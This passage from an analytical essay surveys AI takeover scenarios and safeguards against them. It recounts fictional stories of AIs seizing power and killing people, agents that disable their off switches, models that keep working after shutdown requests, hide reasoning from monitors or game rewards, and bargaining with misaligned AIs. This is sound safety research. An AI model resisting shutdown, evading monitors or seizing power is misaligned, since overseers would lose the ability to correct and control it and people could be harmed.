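Critch and Tsimerman illustrate each category with a story. In the story for the unintentional category, robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy and politics. Solar panels replace farms because they are more profitable than crops. In some regions, pollution rises to levels toxic to people but not to machines. Some people protest violently to regain political control and machines kill them "as pests", while most of the others starve.

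Critch and Tsimerman say that nobody in this story has the goal of killing humans. That is true of the famine, which is a by-product, but the machines that kill the protesters do so to get them out of the way, which makes those deaths a means.

Two rules might settle which category the story belongs to. The first-match rule puts a scenario in the earliest category it fits, in the order unintentional, states, institutions, individuals and AI. The other rule is that if an intent to kill only some people leads to the death of almost everyone, the whole omnicide counts as intentional. Critch and Tsimerman compare this to the legal doctrine of transferred intent, which usually covers someone who shoots at one person and kills another. They extend it to a murder that causes mass killing as collateral damage.

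The rules can conflict here. If a story with both kinds of death fits both categories, the first-match rule makes it unintentional, because that category comes first. Transferred intent makes it intentional if the famine resulted from killing the protesters. If the protesters had no chance of winning, everyone would have starved anyway, so the "unintentional" label is right. But if they could have won and brought back the farms, killing them helped cause the famine, and the omnicide belongs under AI. The story suggests they had little chance, since robots greatly outnumber people, but it is odd for the category to depend on whether the protesters could have won.

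In the story about an AI's intent, a social media AI obtains a copy of a more general AI by bribing and frightening an employee. The two AIs take over the internet and many of the world's robots. People who accept the AIs as a government fight a world war against people who don't, and a large part of humanity dies. The survivors on the winning side live pleasantly until the AIs no longer need them to run the economy. The AIs then harvest the biosphere, including the remaining people, for building material and fuel.

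The harvest is harm as a means, like taking people apart for their atoms. Critch and Tsimerman count it as an intent to kill, but they don't address the problem of closeness: the AIs may intend only to get the material, not to kill anyone. The war is a bigger difficulty, because people on both sides meant to kill their enemies, and the AIs were able to harvest the survivors because their side won. If an intent to kill some people is enough, the first-match rule arguably puts this story under a human category. Critch and Tsimerman put it under AI because no human intended omnicide, but that is a stricter standard than their general rule uses.

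Sorting the deaths separately avoids these problems.

| Deaths | Who causes them | Reason | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famine and pollution | The machine economy | Profit | A by-product |
| Protesters | Machines | To stop them interfering | A means |
| World war | People on both sides, and the AIs | To decide who governs | Mostly a means |
| Harvest | The two AIs | Material and fuel | A means |

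The intentional categories also combine motives that call for different responses. In the story about institutions, governments are fighting robotics companies. After an attack on one company, another releases lethal germs and tries to bargain for its safety with a vaccine. In the story about individuals, some of the killers want to punish humanity for past genocides. An earlier guarantee of safety might have stopped the company that released the germs, but not someone who wanted the punishment for its own sake.

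### When nobody wanted the outcome

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, doubts that labels such as misuse, misalignment and accident help much with realistic scenarios. She imagines a man named Bob whose company will thrive if he buys an AI that plans business strategy and struggle if he doesn't. Bob suspects that if people go on buying such systems, the AIs will control everything within a few hundred years. He buys one anyway, much as businesses use petrol vehicles despite expecting climate change to be a catastrophe. The AIs' real goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name only, and they eventually devote all the resources in the universe to it.

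This looks like misuse, because Bob knew what he was contributing to, but also like misalignment, because the AIs had values that nobody intended. It may have been an accident for the lawmakers who left the decision to people like Bob. Grace argues that the outcome required both Bob's choice and the AIs' values, and that this is a natural way for an economy to destroy the future. The people who lose most are those who had no part in the bargain. Nobody needs to want their loss. It is a by-product for Bob, because his company would do just as well if they kept their share.

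One reply is that the labels still identify problems worth solving, because solving either would prevent the disaster. An aligned AI would leave its resources under Bob's control, and a misaligned one would gain no power if everyone in Bob's position refused to buy it. But if Bob alone refuses, his competitors will buy the AI and his company will fail, so he might gladly sign an agreement that bound all of them.

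Two of the classifications have a category for such cases. Shah and colleagues call a harm structural if changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented it. Critch and Russell created their first type partly because they thought Yampolskiy had assumed that an AI's creators share a single intention. They cite the 2010 flash crash, in which trading programs from many companies interacted and briefly wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market.

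In one of their fictional stories, competing companies automate until they can trade with one another without any people. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen then run low, and people can't agree on when to shut the companies down. The shortages are a by-product, but in the worst version humanity and the companies also go to war. If a company kills people to stay in operation, it harms them as a means. "Diffusion of responsibility" correctly describes who is to blame, but leaves open whether the companies would stop killing people who no longer threatened them.

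### Whose reason, which reason, at which stage

A usable classification would therefore have a separate entry for each harm, not one label for the whole catastrophe. Each entry has to specify whose reason it records, since Bob, the developer and the AI may have different ones, and whether the harm is an end, a means or a by-product for that agent. Otherwise, the classification wouldn't distinguish an AI that would stop killing once people gave up the off switch from one that wouldn't.

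The stage matters because an AI's reasons can change as it gains power. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger classify catastrophes by the AI's power and whose agency is involved. They describe a "young" AI as slightly above human level and improving itself. It is under pressure to act quickly because its owners might switch it off or a rival might overtake it. They argue that at this stage an AI that wants paperclips, one that wants smiles and one that is truly benevolent would all behave almost identically, because each first needs power. The benevolent one might choose a less harmful route, but only if this didn't endanger its success.

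If they are right, deaths during a takeover are weak evidence of the AI's final goals. An AI could kill some people as a means while it is weak, then kill others as a by-product once it is secure and starts to expand. Greenblatt's three routes to mass death separate the takeover from the expansion, though only for the AI's own reasons. Turchin and Denkenberger also list the paperclip and smile maximisers separately, so distorted goals about people could be a fourth kind. These two AIs would look different only after the takeover, when one started making paperclips and the other smiles.

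## Which safeguards work against which kind of harm?

A safeguard can protect people by giving an AI a reason to spare them, or by reducing what it loses by sparing them. For the AI, the reason has to outweigh the loss, and the loss differs between the four versions of the island story.

| Case | A reason to spare people must be worth more than | What would reduce the loss to nothing |
|---|---|---|
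| (a) Waste heat | 2 units | Free shielding |
| (b) Off switch | 100 units | Giving up the switch, or an AI that doesn't mind being switched off |
| (c) Wish to harm | 300 units | Removing the wish |
| (d) Constant smiles | 270 units | Correcting the goal, or a harmless way to keep people smiling |

### Penalties for side effects

An AI that values only a plant's output has no reason to avoid side effects, and nobody can list every possible side effect in advance. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, therefore proposed a general penalty called attainable utility preservation. Developers give the AI some auxiliary goals, which can be random, alongside its main goal. For each possible action, the AI estimates how well it could achieve each auxiliary goal afterwards, and how well it could achieve it after doing nothing instead. It then gives the action a score:

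score = reward − λ × (sum of the differences ÷ sum of the values after doing nothing)

The differences include gains as well as losses, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the AI on the island has two auxiliary goals and could score 10 on each after doing nothing. If it runs the plant with shielding, it could score 12 and 10, so the differences add up to 2. If it runs the plant without shielding, the residents die. The second goal needs their help, so the AI could score only 12 and 0, and the differences add up to 12. Dividing by 20 gives 0.1 and 0.6, so the AI compares 998 − 0.1λ with 1,000 − 0.6λ and shields the residents if λ is above 4. If killing them carried the same penalty in the other cases, λ would have to be above 200 to protect them in (b) and above 600 in (c). Above about 10,000, the AI would not run the plant at all.

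Turner and colleagues tried the method in five small grid puzzles. An ordinary agent pushed a crate irretrievably into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its own off switch. An agent that had the penalty and planned several steps ahead passed all five. It left the switch alone because the penalty also applies to gains in ability, and an AI that can't be switched off is better able to achieve almost any goal. A simpler version that looked only one step ahead still disabled the switch. In one puzzle, as few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects. A year later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) showed that a single random goal could prevent many side effects in more complex settings.

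The method has several known failures. The penalty covers the residents' deaths only if they affect the AI's ability to achieve either auxiliary goal. *Low impact agency* (2023) explains that an AI could also build a second machine to do the damage, because such penalties measure only what the original AI can do.

Other problems come from comparing each action with doing nothing. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that doing nothing is dangerous for an AI driving a car on a motorway. In a chaotic world, almost any action eventually changes a great deal, including the weather. An AI that predicts consequences very well might therefore do nothing unless developers tell it which changes are bad, a task the general penalty was meant to avoid.

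### Side effects in language-model agents

Research on language-model agents has mostly measured side effects rather than trained models to avoid them, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models 150 harmless coding tasks. On average, the models completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing a specific harm the researchers checked for. In one task, the user wanted a script to add one file to another without duplicating the text if run again. The agent did this by emptying the first file, which the user had not asked it to change. The researchers had reworded ordinary requests until weaker models caused harm, so the result reveals little about how often this happens in everyday use.

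*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) put traps in office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Eleven models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. A prompt requiring confirmation reduced such changes by 52–71% in three models, but their success rates fell by 13–17 percentage points.

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) used a fixed program to flag destructive commands, such as deleting files or dropping a database, and penalized them during training. A small model trained this way averaged 0.66 violations per task, compared with 3.71 for a model rewarded only for success. It also took about three times as many productive actions, so the drop in violations didn't come from doing less. But both models completed only about a tenth of the tasks, so the result may not carry over to more capable models. When Li and Shi used a penalty without any reward for success, the model stopped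 completing tasks altogether, which they call the inaction trap.

Their penalty works only for actions that developers can list and a program can recognise. It also has to become part of what the AI cares about. Otherwise, as Byrnes warns, the AI may learn only to avoid getting caught.

### Slight concern and slower growth

In (a), an AI that valued the residents' survival at 3 units would protect them. Greenblatt thinks similarly slight concern could often be enough to protect people in a real industrial expansion, but competition between AIs, among other things, could stop it from working.

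Limits on the pace of expansion would help with competition between AIs if they applied to all of them, because an AI that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals. A limit could also protect people from AIs that are completely indifferent to them. For instance, a cap of 1,000 terawatts on fusion power would keep the warming from waste heat to about 0.6 °C and still allow 50 times today's power use. But after a takeover, only the AIs themselves could enforce the cap.

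In (b), concern worth 3 units would achieve nothing. A cap wouldn't help either, because the AI is killing people to keep its plant running, not to expand it.

### Making an AI willing to be switched off

An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a broader 2015 definition by Soares and colleagues, under which a corrigible AI also doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes.

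Directly rewarding an agent for accepting shutdown, or punishing it for refusing, can backfire. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes an agent that has to cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request. If developers punish it for refusing, it detours to press a button that blocks such requests. If they reward it for accepting, it goes back over the tile to get more requests.

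Hudson's solution is to let the agent refuse any correction without penalty, so that it gains nothing by trying to prevent one. Developers then score each action as if the agent had refused, even if it accepts, and add a small bonus for accepting. The agent must also choose each action by its immediate score, without planning for later scores.

Suppose that killing the island's residents takes 1 unit of effort and the bonus is 1 unit. An AI that could ignore the off switch would get 1,000 units by sparing the residents and 999 by killing them. With the bonus, sparing them and accepting shutdown scores 1,001, while killing them and accepting shutdown scores 1,000. The AI therefore spares them and leaves the switch working. If killing took no effort, as in the original example, the two options would tie. Hudson notes that blocking corrections must always leave the AI at least slightly worse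 off.

The method can remove an AI's reason to use harm as a means, but it doesn't stop an AI that wants harm as an end. By the same calculation, the AI in (c) would get 1,300 units for killing the residents and 1,001 for sparing them, so it would kill them and then let anyone left switch it off.

Hudson proves that the method works for a wide range of goals, provided the agent actually pursues the new score. The method worked in small grid puzzles, and when Hudson described such a goal to language models in a prompt, they hid their reasoning from a monitor much less often. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a different approach and proves an upper limit on the probability of a safety violation if the AI's learning and planning errors are small. Neither proof shows how to make a large language model acquire the right goal.

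*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily seven current models stop when told to. It inserted requests to stop into recordings of coding work and let the models check whether a request carried a valid signature. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7%. Some models continued even after confirming that the request was genuine, and their output gave finishing the work as the reason.

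Without the signature check, Claude Fable 5's failure rate on one set of tasks rose from 0% to 23%. But a model that stops readily can also stop for fake requests. When the researchers hid 32 of these in files, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 and Fable 5 for only one. The models had no chance to harm anyone to keep running, so the tests show whether a model obeys but not how far it would go to avoid shutdown.

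### Goals that are easy to satisfy

An AI that wants only a limited amount has no reason to expand beyond it, but may still have reason to harm people who could stop it from getting that amount. Suppose the AI on the island needs 800 units, values reaching that amount at 1,000 and gains nothing from any further output. In (a), it can shield the residents and still produce 998 units, so it loses nothing. In (b), sparing the residents leaves a 10% chance that their switch will leave it with nothing, which lowers its expected value by 100.

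But it does make the AI easier to bargain with. If the residents gave the AI 800 units from a store, and it trusted them not to take the units back, it would have no reason to attack.

### Deals with a misaligned AI

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein develop the idea of bargaining in "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024). They argue that people and misaligned AIs would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by attacking, although both would be better off if neither attacked. People attack by switching the AI off or retraining it, and the AI attacks by disempowering people.

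| | The AI keeps the peace | The AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | People 3, AI 3 | People 0, AI 5 |
| People attack | People 5, AI 0 | People 1, AI 1 |

Attacking gives a side 5 points instead of 3 if the other side keeps the peace, and 1 point instead of 0 if the other side attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 1 point each.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. People and AIs could then trade repeatedly, and a war would end that trade. If future trade is worth 4 points to each side, peace is worth 7 points and a surprise attack is worth 5. A side that expects an attack would still do better by attacking, so trade makes peace stable only if each side trusts the other to keep it. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be needlessly harmed would have little effect by itself.

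One objection is that a much stronger AI need not keep its side of the bargain. If its machines do everything better than people, trade may be worth almost nothing to it. Peace is then worth 3 points again, an attack is worth 5, and no court can make the AI pay damages. An economist might reply that even such an AI could gain by leaving some work to people. But it would gain more by replacing them if the land and energy that keep them alive were worth more than their work.

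Deals are most useful while people and AIs are roughly equal in strength, which is also when an AI has the strongest motive to kill for power. A far stronger AI might still keep a deal, because it would gain so little by breaking it that slight concern for people, or a wish to be trusted by other AIs, would be enough to stop it. An AI that had neither motive would have no reason to keep the deal.

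In principle, people could also give the AI in (c) more than 300 units to leave them alone. But it would still want to harm them, and giving in would encourage other AIs to make threats.

### Preventing a wish to harm

It would be safer to prevent models from becoming spiteful in the first place. Macé and colleagues suggest several changes to training that would make spite less useful. Developers could select models by their own scores instead of by whether they beat their rivals, and replace zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills. They could also give models some reward for benefiting others, search for situations that provoke spiteful behaviour and penalise it, and filter out examples in which people retaliate for no benefit. Nobody has yet published measurements of how much these changes reduce spite in language models, partly because researchers lack good tests to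 distinguish spite from reasonable punishment.

Changing the text that models learn from has measured effects, though mostly on whether a model seeks power or avoids shutdown. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding documents about well-behaved AIs worked better than removing discussion of AI. Marks and colleagues also recommend adding good AI characters to the training data.

Inoculation prompting leaves the bad examples in the training data but adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model trained on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. During training, an instruction told the model that it always spoke Spanish. When the instruction was removed after training, the model answered in English but still used capitals. Because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish,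 the model had less to learn from the Spanish in the answers. An instruction asking for insecure code works the same way when a model is trained on insecure code.

In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that the technique reduced unwanted behaviour in four settings without much loss of useful skills. Instructions that were better at provoking the behaviour before training also gave better protection. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks methods that shape a model's persona could also help where developers can't reliably reward good behaviour, for instance because it is hard to design tasks that can't be cheated.

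The protection is incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious and evil, and the model still gave misaligned answers under some other instructions, including harmless ones. In 2026, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk reduced this problem by leaving the instruction off examples they were confident were safe. These were 5% of the data, but the researchers repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. The unwanted behaviour then appeared no more often than in a model trained on clean data.

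These experiments measured what models said and did. It is unclear whether emergently misaligned models want anyone to suffer, and so whether inoculation prevents them from wanting it.

### Keeping a distorted goal correctable

In (d), the AI already cares about people, so making it care more about their smiles would make matters worse. Its developers need to be able to correct its goal. Hudson lists three reasons they might have to: they specified the goal badly, the AI learned a different one, or what people want has changed. Any of these could happen when the goal is a measure of welfare.

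Willingness to accept correction isn't enough if the AI acts before anyone notices a mistake in its goal. A corrigible AI that maximised smiles would accept a new goal, but it might already have paralysed everyone's faces. Developers could limit it to telling jokes until they had checked whether people's lives were improving, and allow drugs or surgery only much later, if at all. Turner and colleagues similarly treat choosing a goal as a process in which developers repeatedly observe the AI and revise its instructions. The AI then needs to avoid making a better goal impossible to achieve.

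An AI might also change the people who are supposed to correct it. If its goal is universal approval, it could rewire everyone's brain so that nobody objects to what it does, even if it would still accept correction. Hudson's method would remove the AI's reason to rewire people to avoid correction, but the AI would still have a reason to rewire them to gain their approval. Developers should therefore avoid making a rough measure of welfare permanent, and should judge the results partly by the views of people the AI has not influenced.

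### When remedies conflict

Reducing spite could make an AI easier to exploit, because rivals that knew about the change would have less reason to fear revenge. Macé and colleagues worry that an aligned AI with a reputation for being less spiteful might get worse deals from misaligned ones.

They expect this effect to be small, because other AIs may not know how spiteful an AI is, or may have committed to a strategy before finding out. If alignment fails, the change would mostly affect misaligned AIs, whose losses matter less to people.

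Adding partial concern for people could be more dangerous than adding none. If developers try to make the AI in (a) care a little about the residents, it may care about their smiles instead. The developers would then have replaced a problem that takes 2 units to solve with one that takes 270. Tomasik raises this worry about near misses. Aiming to leave people alone unless they ask for help might be safer than aiming to make their lives as good as possible, because the AI would have less reason to alter them.

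Side-effect penalties can conflict with corrigibility. An AI that is penalized for changing what would have happened without it may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward and then put the vase back so that it breaks. One proposed solution is to keep rewarding the AI for as long as the vase is safe. Lindner and colleagues point out that this would give the AI a new reason to avoid shutdown, since it would lose the later rewards.

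Deals with an AI have a similar problem. A promise not to switch off or retrain an AI may persuade it to cooperate, but it also stops people from correcting a goal they later find harmful. People could instead promise payment and keep the right to shut it down, though an AI that expected to lose everything in a shutdown would probably ask for a larger payment.

### Should the split guide priorities?

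In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt doubts that moderate disagreements about how many people an AI takeover would kill should change what people do. Someone who expects a takeover to kill 25% of people and someone who expects it to kill 90% should act in much the same way, because a takeover would leave people without power and probably make the future much worse even if most of them survived. His point is about the number of deaths, but it also applies to the AI's motives, because preventing a takeover would prevent the largest harms whether they were an end, a means or a by-product.

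His estimates support this. Making takeover a tenth less likely would cut the risk of extinction from takeover by a tenth, while halving the chance that AIs actively want to kill everyone would cut that risk by only about 7%.

But this calculation counts only extinctions, and an AI that wanted people to suffer might keep them alive. Macé and colleagues think reducing spite is most likely to matter if alignment fails, because it could leave us with an indifferent AI instead of a cruel one. Some of the measures, such as scoring models on their own results, may also take few resources. Preventing takeover can reasonably remain the main priority while a few researchers work on making a failure less terrible.

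The AI's motive also affects which methods could prevent a takeover. If an AI would attack only because it fears being switched off, an offer of trade might persuade it not to, but an AI that wants to hurt people could accept the same offer and use what it gains to prepare an attack.
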